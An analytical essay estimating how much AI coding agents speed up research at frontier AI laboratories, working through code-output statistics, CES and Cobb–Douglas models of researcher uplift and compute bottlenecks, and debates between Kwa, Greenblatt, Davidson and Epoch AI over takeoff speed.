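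The figure of 52 comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test shows that Claude has become far better at this kind of optimization, but the figure measures how much faster the finished program runs, not how much faster anyone works. The figure also depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup for real training runs.

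Anthropic describes the eightfold figure as the output of the typical engineer, but Kwa points out that it is an average, calculated by dividing total code by the number of people who contributed any in the previous twelve months. A few people running many agents could account for much of the increase. The average was flat from 2021 to 2024, then reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

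According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site, the figure of 45 appears in an amended version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic filed the original in October for its planned sale of shares. If Anthropic counted code the same way in both quarters, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months, after rising about 40% in the previous three.

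Other evidence supports a large increase but makes the size of this one hard to interpret. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues tracked individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a 5.1-fold rise in commits per engineer since December 2025. Lines of code per engineer rose about 18-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but the average commit seems to have become several times longer, which could mean that each contains more useful work or just more code.

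Wilmers and colleagues also checked the quality of agents' code. Engineers deleted or undid this code within 90 days no more often than code that the same person had written by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. This is fairly good evidence that agents' code works, but weaker evidence that it is useful, since engineers may have no reason to delete a working tool that nobody needs.

In April, Anthropic published a system card describing the abilities and risks of its model Mythos Preview. In it, Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and that the speedup was mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. AI could still have made researchers much faster, because overall progress also depends on computing power. The statement may also be out of date, since METR's estimate for October was close to a doubling.

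### OpenAI and Google

The figures OpenAI released in the summer mainly measure how much its researchers use agents. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labor, up from less than one in June.

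Anthropic has a similar measure. In August, its interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, and in its research organization they worked 19 hours for every employee hour. Neither company's ratio measures speedup, because an agent may spend hours on something that a person would have done in minutes or wouldn't have done at all. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a researcher's, Anthropic's research organization would be producing 20 times as much as it would without agents, far above any of the uplift estimates.

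OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began tracking this. An experiment is closer to a research result than a line of code is, but researchers can raise the count by running smaller experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers lines of code, experiments and how researchers spend their time, and says the company's agents perform unevenly.

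For Google, the available figure is the share of code that AI writes. TechSpot reports that this rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and then to 75%. The figure covers all of Google, so it may not describe its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. It also doesn't show how much more code the company produces. AI would write 75% of the code if it took over three-quarters of the existing work and the total stayed the same, or if people wrote as much as before and AI added three times that amount, which would quadruple the total. The share of research that AI leads has the same limitation. At Anthropic that share is 26%, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

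### From eight times the code to an uplift of 2.8

Kwa estimates researcher uplift, U, from the growth in code, M. The basic version assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI (s = 0.5), that AI speeds up only coding, and that new lines of code are as useful as old ones. It also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

The CES formula for U requires g, the speedup on each hour of coding, which outsiders can't observe. They can observe M, which depends on both the speed of coding and the time spent on it. If researchers now spend a share x of their time coding, then

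M = g·x/s

Replacing x with the share that makes output largest gives

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

For any value of σ, this equation and the CES formula determine g and U. At σ = 1, researchers don't change how they divide their time, so g equals M and U equals M^s. The square root of 8 is 2.83.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
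| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

U hardly changes across the rows, even though they describe very different laboratories. At σ = 0.5, researchers spend most of their time on other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become 23 times as fast. At σ = 2, they spend most of their time coding, so a 4.8-fold speedup is enough for the same increase. The 23-fold speedup applies to work of limited value, so it helps about as much as the 4.8-fold speedup does on work of high value.

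The two effects cancel so neatly because M happens to be close to 7.4. For values of σ near 1,

ln U ≈ s·ln M + s(1−s)·[(ln M)²/2 − ln M]·(σ−1)

The term (ln M)²/2 appears because a given coding speedup is worth more when σ is higher. The term −ln M appears because researchers spend more time coding when σ is higher, so the same amount of code implies a smaller speedup. The two terms cancel when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.4, and at M = 8 their sum is only 0.08.

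This is why Kwa prefers to estimate uplift from the amount of code rather than the speed of coding. Over the same range of σ, a tenfold increase in coding speed would imply an uplift of anywhere from 2.3 to 5.5.

The estimate is much more sensitive to s. If researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, U at σ = 1 would be 8^0.3, or about 1.9. If they spent 70%, it would be about 4.3. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values people thought reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary s.

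### Uneven and wordy code

AI probably helps more with a quick script for making a chart than with the code that controls a large experiment. Kwa allows for this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, which are complements with a σ of 0.5, and by setting the speedup on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in code implies that they now write low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Most of the extra lines are then low-stakes, and U falls to 2.5. U would be 2.3 if low-stakes work originally took 90% of coding time, and 2.7 if it took 30%.

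Code written with AI may also take more lines to do the same job. Among ten developers in METR's first trial who completed tasks both with and without AI, finished changes were about 1.8 times as long with AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times, for which Kwa's uneven model gives an uplift between 1.8 and 2.1.

Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count much more than twofold. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times its old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier. Most of the later rise to 8 times should therefore be real. But Kwa notes that if coding becomes very fast, researchers may no longer have time to read the code, and it could become more bloated.

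As with the analyst's dashboard, the extra code must have some minimum value. If a researcher is using their time sensibly and writes a tool 25 times as fast as by hand, each line must be worth at least 1/25 as much as an ordinary line. This minimum is very low, and it doesn't apply if people are coding for fun.

The basic figure would rise from 2.8 to 3.2 if AI also made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, and Kwa thinks the uplift could be below 2 only if the code count contained large errors and AI helped little with other work.

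Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into a single measure. Rush suggests AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of what remains might have very little value. Code output would then have increased about 2.7 times in real terms instead of 8, and the basic equations would give an uplift of 1.5 to 1.8 for σ between 0.5 and 2. Rush also worries more than Kwa about who counts as a contributor. For example, if people who rarely wrote code have dropped out of the count, the average would rise even if everyone else worked as before.

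### Forty-five times the code

Kwa made these estimates before Anthropic published the third-quarter figure. The next table is a new calculation, not Kwa's, that applies the same equations to M = 45.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 116 | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 27 | 84% | 9.6 |
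| 2 | 23 | 96% | 12 |

The estimate is no longer robust to σ. The two terms that nearly canceled at M = 8 now differ by 3.4, so U is about forty times as sensitive to σ. A researcher with 45 times as much code could be about 4 to 12 times as productive, even if every line is as useful as it was in 2024.

Data on how researchers spend their time could narrow the range. At σ = 2, they would spend almost all of it coding, which doesn't fit what we know of Anthropic, where the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*). If researchers spend no more than half their time coding, σ is at most 1 and U is at most 6.7. But the meeting data cover all staff, and it isn't clear what counts as coding anymore. The share of employees' Claude sessions spent managing agents, such as writing plans for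 them or building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%.

The speedups in the table are also very high. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding can at most double their coding hours, so coding must be at least 22.5 times as fast for any value of σ. Kwa thought 23 was about the highest believable speedup for the second quarter. Either coding sped up a lot over the summer, or many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones.

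Anthropic's figures suggest that some of the lines are not comparable. Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed in September. If its share were exactly 90% and output per engineer were 45 times the 2024 level, the other 10% would be 4.5 times as much code as an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers are surely not writing that much more by hand. Claude's share may be closer to 98%, or the count may include files generated by other software, as Anthropic acknowledged its earlier count did.

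People also can't read most of what the agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) describes an estimate from Wilmers and colleagues that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read one week's output from their agents. The agents spend more time waiting for human input than working. Kwa expected code to become bloated under these conditions.

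A large discount for low-value code would return the estimate to about its earlier value. If only one new line in five is worth as much as a line from 2024, the useful increase is ninefold, and U is between 2.8 and 3.2 for σ from 0.5 to 2. The jump from 8 to 45 could therefore mean that researcher uplift has more than doubled since the spring or that it has barely changed.

### Greenblatt's lower estimate

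In April, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated researcher uplift at Anthropic at about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt stresses that this is an imprecise, low-confidence guess. It rests partly on an impression that employees who have thought about the question in detail would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Greenblatt also thinks an uplift of 4 would have implications that are hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. By Greenblatt's conversion, it would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic said was well out of reach. It would also shorten Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that can fully automate coding from about four years away to about 1.3. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already more capable than expected, and the rest from faster progress afterward. Such a large change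 in the forecast is a good reason to want evidence beyond a poll, though it is not itself evidence against an uplift of 4.

When Greenblatt wrote, Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it conducted the poll. It later described the sample and the question, which was worded better than it might have been. We still don't know how long respondents spent answering or whether they distinguished working faster from having more help. Greenblatt would rather survey a few employees who understand these distinctions well than a representative sample of people who don't.

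With s = 0.5 and σ = 1, an uplift of 1.55 corresponds to about 2.4 times as much useful code. Anthropic counted 5.8 to 8 times as much code around then, so Greenblatt's estimate fits the code data only if well over half of the code added nothing, or if researchers spent much less than half their time coding before AI. Rush's assumptions about wordy and useless code come close to meeting the first condition. Greenblatt and Kwa therefore disagree more about how much of a laboratory's new code is useful than about how the laboratory works. Anthropic could help settle this by examining a sample of its new code.

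### Two estimates of σ

Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, while Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for software on GitHub. The two figures describe substitution between different inputs. Kwa's is between code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. The GitHub estimate is between the output of one stage of software development and the human effort at the next, such as commits and the work of turning them into a pull request. A researcher may be able to test more ideas instead of thinking longer about each one, but a reviewer with twice as many commits still has to read them.

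The estimates also make opposite assumptions about people's time. Kwa assumes researchers can move freely between coding and other work. With σ = 0.25, they would then spend only 1.5% of their time coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would need to code about 270 times as fast, which Kwa reasonably rejects.

Demirer and colleagues instead hold the effort at each stage fixed. If half of a laboratory's staff could only code, they would keep coding even when nobody needed more code, so we could infer nothing about σ from an eightfold rise in code, and much less about uplift. With effort fixed, eight times the code multiplies output by 2.8 at σ = 1, but by only 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and 1.26 at σ = 0.25. Kwa's estimate is robust to σ only if researchers can change how they spend their time. Most researchers probably can, but specialized engineers and reviewers are less able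 to.

Kwa's lower bound also assumes that useful code rose the full eightfold. If it rose only 2.7 times, as Rush's numbers imply, a σ of 0.25 would require researchers to code about seven times as fast and spend 19% of their time coding. Both are believable, so the code data would no longer rule out the GitHub estimate, even if researchers can shift their time between tasks.

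## Computing power as the other input to AI research

Researchers who work 2.75 times as fast don't produce 2.75 times as much research if they have no more chips than before, because they need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for R&D in 2024 went into the final training runs of its models, while the rest went into experiments and other training that never directly became part of a product.

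A laboratory can adopt a coding tool in a week, but the largest data centers take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a timeline of four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion cluster. A single company may be able to get chips sooner by outbidding other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Over a few months, though, it is reasonable to treat a laboratory's computing power as fixed.

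The agents that speed up researchers also run on chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run models that write code had grown 100-fold in six months, though Cunningham and colleagues think this share is probably still small. Some skeptics doubt that laboratories would give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of scarce chips. A reply on the AI newsletter Interconnects is that if those researchers made fast progress, their efficiency gains would save far more computing power than they used.

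### What faster researchers can do with the same chips

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and bugs ruin 20 of them. If researchers use their extra time to catch every bug beforehand, they get 100 useful results instead of 80. If they also stop the half of experiments that have a clear answer by the midpoint, the same chips can run 133. Training code that runs twice as fast would double that to 267, and experiments a quarter of the size would raise the total to more than 1,000. Researchers could also choose better ideas to test, which would make each result more valuable.

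These numbers are invented, and each method has limits. Once a laboratory has no ruined experiments, it can gain nothing more by preventing them. If a program already gets half of its chips' theoretical maximum performance, better code can at most double its speed.

Smaller experiments offer the largest saving in the example, but a laboratory that tested everything on small models could miss many of the improvements that matter for large ones. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence from the first, most expensive stage of training, where better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones.

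### From researcher uplift to AI progress

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sums up the effect of both inputs in a rule of thumb:

R&D speedup = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labor is researcher uplift, and compute is the factor by which computing power for experiments has grown. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research. If compute stays the same, a 1% increase in uplift speeds up research by about 0.55%. Greenblatt proposes the rule only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

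Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which faster research doesn't provide. This gives

AI progress speedup = ⅔ × R&D speedup + ⅓

In Kwa's model, a 23-fold speedup in coding produces a researcher uplift of about 2.75 when σ between code and other work is 0.5. With no extra chips, research then goes 2.75^0.55 = 1.74 times as fast, and AI progress goes 1.5 times as fast. The table shows how much these speeds depend on the exponent.

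| Labor exponent | R&D speedup at an uplift of 2.75 | AI progress speedup at an uplift of 2.75 | Uplift needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.74 | 1.50 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.03 | 1.69 | 3.7 |

By far the largest loss in this chain is in the step from coding speed to uplift, before computing power enters. But the last column shows that the exponent matters a great deal to anyone watching for a doubling of AI progress. Anthropic said in April that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. If it meant ten times the fourfold gain in its staff poll, the labor exponent would have to be about 0.25. Greenblatt is very skeptical of that, and says the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, seems to require an uplift of about 8 for a doubling.

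The rule can also be used in reverse to estimate uplift from METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the company's rate of progress had doubled by October and AI assistance accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. That implies an uplift of about 4.2 at Greenblatt's preferred exponent, and from 3.1 to 14 across the full range of exponents. An uplift of 4.2 is higher than Kwa's central estimate for the spring and near the bottom of the range suggested by the later 45-fold rise in code, so the figures are at least compatible.

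### Checking the exponents and the split

Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company spends its research budget as productively as possible, each input's exponent equals its share of the budget. If an extra dollar were more productive spent on chips than on staff, the company would buy more chips until the returns were equal. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of developing a model, which suggests a labor exponent of about 0.33. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for cognitive labor in R&D generally, because labor makes up about 70% of R&D spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite an estimate of 0.67 for OpenAI. Greenblatt's range of 0.3 to 0.7 covers the available figures, but they aren't clear evidence for a value in the middle.

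We can check the split between algorithms and larger training runs against growth rates. If a model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of its yearly growth. Cunningham and colleagues give yearly growth of 4 to 5 times for training compute and 3 to 10 times for algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows 4.5-fold, algorithms would account for between 42% and 60% of progress. Even with tenfold growth in efficiency, algorithms would account for two-thirds only if training compute grew no more than about threefold a year.

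Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 46% as software's share of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. With that share, an uplift of 2.75 would make AI progress 1.34 times as fast instead of 1.5. The true share is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress nearly tenfold.

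Research can move quickly even when the AI progress speedup is low, because laboratories keep adding chips. The speedup compares progress with and without AI assistance, given the same chips. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even with no uplift. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while uplift rose to 3.5, research would become about five times as fast, with more chips contributing a factor of 2.5 and faster researchers a factor of 2.

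For the same reason, a shortage of chips could cancel much of the benefit of AI assistance. Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which computing power is the only input to research, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. When they added human researchers with an exponent of 0.67, the slowdown was still about 45%, because OpenAI's staff had been growing much more slowly than its computing power. Neither version includes labor from AI, which could grow much faster than the staff.

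### When more labor can't make up for chips

Greenblatt's rule is a Cobb–Douglas formula, so it assumes that σ between labor and computing power is 1. This is a different σ from the one between coding and a researcher's other work. A laboratory can't quickly turn surplus researchers into chips, so the formula for fixed effort applies:

R&D speedup = [0.55·U^ρ + 0.45]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The next table compares an uplift of 2.75 with one of 100, which is well outside the range for which Greenblatt offers the rule.

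| σ | R&D speedup at U = 2.75 | AI progress speedup at U = 2.75 | R&D speedup at U = 100 | Ceiling on R&D speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.36 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.83 | 1.70 | 1.47 | 7.4 | 49 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 1.50 | 13 | None |
| 2.58 | 1.88 | 1.59 | 41 | None |

At an uplift of 2.75, σ matters less than the exponent unless σ is very low. Anyone estimating the current speedup can reasonably use Greenblatt's rule without settling the value of σ. At an uplift of 100, the R&D speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 41, so takeoff forecasts depend heavily on σ.

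### Two answers from the same four laboratories

Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and how laboratories have responded is some evidence about σ. If σ is below 1, an input that becomes cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, a test that Jones and Tonetti applied to computers in the wider economy. If computing power became 100 times cheaper relative to pay, the ratio of a laboratory's spending on chips to its spending on pay would fall to a tenth of its old level at a σ of 0.5, but rise 100-fold at a σ of 2.

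In fact laboratories have spent a rising share of their budgets on chips, which looks like good evidence against a tight bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and only DeepMind's cover the whole period. Whitfill and Wu compared changes in computing power per employee with changes in the price of computing power relative to pay. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labor and computing power strong substitutes.

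They then repeated the analysis using the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its latest models, because useful experiments may have to get larger as models do. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without more large experiments.

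The answers differ because the price of a calculation has fallen while the price of a large experiment has risen. Suppose each calculation gets a third cheaper in a year but experiments need four times as many calculations. Each experiment then costs about 2.7 times as much. If researchers' pay stays the same and σ is 0.5, a laboratory should spend about 1.6 times as much on experiments, relative to pay, as it did before. Complementarity between researchers and experiments therefore predicts the rising share of spending on chips. So the spending argument is evidence against strong complementarity between researchers and raw computing power, but not between researchers and large experiments.

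More recent growth rates also make the test on raw computing power less clear. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures showing that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories two- to threefold. If a laboratory's computing power grew at the world rate and its price fell by 30% a year relative to pay, the share of spending that goes to chips would have risen only if staff grew less than about 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world rate, so the share they spend on chips may still have risen.

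Whitfill and Wu see a reason to doubt their first estimate. If raw computing power were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 with a different calculation of chip prices. At 0.89, labor and computing power are weak complements.

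The second estimate has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing power for research. They assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much for research as for training. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power that year went to experiments, although the two may define training differently. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments a laboratory can run never changes. After adjustment for training compute, the only variation left to explain is in the number of staff. An estimate of σ near zero from such data is weak evidence that researchers can't do more with a fixed number of large experiments.

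Whether raw computing power or large experiments is the right input depends on how much researchers can learn from small models, which we can't determine from budgets. If Josephson's finding holds widely, large experiments are closer to the right input, even though Whitfill and Wu couldn't measure them well.

### Epoch AI's case for a ceiling and Davidson's replies

Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, but noted that complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy. For example, a study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval found a σ of 0.7 between labor and capital. Epoch AI argued that a value this low would stop any software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, quotes this argument and responds to it.

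Davidson reconstructs the reasoning with equal weights on labor and computing power, which puts the ceiling at about six times the current pace of software progress. Economists' estimates of σ for other industries range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times the current pace. Davidson thinks σ in AI research is probably higher than most of these estimates, between 0.83 and 1.

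The manufacturing estimates of σ come from situations in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two. A software intelligence explosion would increase labor by many factors of ten while the number of chips stayed the same. This is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure, but the true σ at such extremes could as easily be lower as higher.

Davidson also notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. A factory might need years to do this, but very fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. They would still have to find out which new methods worked, and if that took experiments, the shortage of chips would slow the reorganization too.

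Another objection is that the manufacturing data show the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. If that is right, a sixfold ceiling on the speedup leaves almost no room for further gains from researchers who are better than the best people or think faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and the respondents may not have considered whether the company would have enough chips.

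Davidson also argues that the number of experiments matters more than the number of chips. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Skeptics can answer that only experiments close to the size of the latest models count. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments must have fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving. But a laboratory's experiments depend on its own supply of computing power. If that supply has grown as fast as its largest training run, the laboratory can still run as many experiments at 1% of that size as before.

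Finally, Davidson thinks the ceilings themselves are implausibly low. With unlimited, extremely capable researchers, a laboratory could optimize every part of its code, design far better experiments, and look for improvements that need little computing power. Davidson thinks this would surely raise the pace of software progress at least tenfold, which would rule out a σ of 0.7.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports this with a thought experiment about three companies with the same total amount of computing power. The first has to use it very quickly, the second has a normal amount of time, and the third has 50 times as much time as the second, 50 times as many staff, and only world-class researchers. The first would probably achieve far less than the second, so the third should achieve far more than the second, at least ten times as much and perhaps twenty.

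The comparison makes a very low ceiling harder to believe, since it would be a coincidence if extra labor stopped helping at exactly the level laboratories have today. But extra labor could be very valuable to the rushed company, which has more chips than its staff can use well, and much less valuable to the third, which has far more labor than its chips can keep up with. The conclusion still depends on a guess about how much better experiments could get, which is what Davidson and the skeptics disagree about.

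Even within Davidson's range, the value of σ would matter fairly early. Davidson says that values between 0.83 and 1 give similar predictions until labor has grown by several factors of ten. By the formula above, though, a thousandfold uplift would make research about 14 times as fast at a σ of 0.83 and 45 times at a σ of 1.

### What 2026 has added

Tadepalli's October paper uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and notes that similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67. These values are less relevant than they seem because they describe substitution between research tasks, or between human researchers and the computing power that runs AI researchers. They also come from earlier models that drew largely on economy-wide data about capital and labor. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

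Cunningham and colleagues consider labor and experiments, but offer no new estimate and call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and computing power, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

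Managers could probably provide useful evidence about the exponents, but much less about σ. With a labor weight of 0.55, doubling the researchers would raise progress by about 38% if σ is 0.5, 46% if it is 1, and 52% if it is 2.58. Few managers could estimate their team's progress accurately enough to tell these values apart. An experiment would distinguish them better if it gave some teams many times more labor but no more chips for experiments. Hiring that many people would be impractical, but laboratories could use AI agents instead. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using agents to make the experiment cheaper.

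## Whether the human share of research keeps shrinking

Amdahl's law and the CES formula give ceilings for a fixed division of work between people and AI. People who expect a fast takeoff object that this division keeps changing. AI has taken over most of the coding and now carries out many experiments, so a ceiling calculated from today's human tasks may stop applying before anyone reaches it. This is probably the most serious objection to arguments about scarce human effort. It is a weaker answer to arguments about scarce chips, because data centers still have to be built even if researchers' work is automated.

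Suppose AI does 90% of what researchers used to spend their time on, and people do the other 10% as slowly as before. Research can then go at most 10 times as fast. If AI does its part 100 times as fast as people did, research goes 9.2 times as fast overall, and making AI another ten times faster raises that only to 9.9. If AI instead takes over half of what people still do, the limit doubles to 20 and the overall speedup rises to 16.8.

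### Better machines or fewer human tasks

Benjamin Jones's 2025 model of research, in which a team divides a fixed budget between people and machines, allows both kinds of progress. In this model, how much AI speeds up research overall depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

In Jones's main example, machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending, and σ between tasks is 0.5. The table uses Jones's formula to calculate the factor by which research speeds up in this example.

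| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as today | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | None |

If machines take over no more tasks, going from ten times as productive to infinitely productive raises the speedup only from 1.7 to 2.25. Taking over half of the human tasks at ten times the productivity raises it to 4.1. But taking over more tasks helps little if the machines aren't very good at them. Machines that took over everything at today's productivity would make research only 2.25 times as fast, and if they were barely cheaper than people to begin with, there would be no gain. For research to go ten times as fast, machines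 must take over about half of the human tasks, however productive they are.

Jones likens this case to Amdahl's law, but in his model halving the human share quadruples the ceiling instead of doubling it, because the team also moves its budget to the tasks that are still slow. The value of σ comes partly from earlier work by Ahmadpoor and Jones on hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where the median estimate was about 0.5. They compared teams of different people, so the figure may not hold when machines replace people.

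"Machines" covers everything in the budget except people. If AI improves only half of what machines do, the ceiling in the first row falls from 2.25 to 1.44. In an AI laboratory, much of the other half would be the chips that run experiments. The last row has no ceiling only because the formula lets those chips become infinitely productive too. Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up progress enormously in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, and perhaps only modestly in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development. AI research is somewhere in between.

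### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic now publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates each kind of model-development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement, through assistance and collaboration, to work that AI leads and then work that AI does alone. AI leads a task if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or higher, and Claude did none of it alone.

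To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings.

Claude may overrate its own contribution, but a constant bias wouldn't explain such a large rise. A bigger problem is that tasks move up in whole levels. With more than 90% of the work at the level of collaboration or higher, many tasks may have been just short of the next level, so a fairly small improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of them past it. The next six months could bring a much larger or much smaller change. The list of tasks also comes from July, when staff were already doing some work only because Claude had reduced the effort it took, so Claude's share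 of the work that researchers did before AI is probably lower than 26%.

The index also doesn't show what share of the work to put into Amdahl's law. If the tasks that Claude leads once took 26% of researchers' time and now took none, and nothing else had changed, researchers would be only 1.35 times as fast. If everything at the level of collaboration or higher took no time, they would be more than ten times as fast. The actual speedup must be between these extremes, because supervising takes some time and collaboration saves some. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, the month of the 26% figure, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

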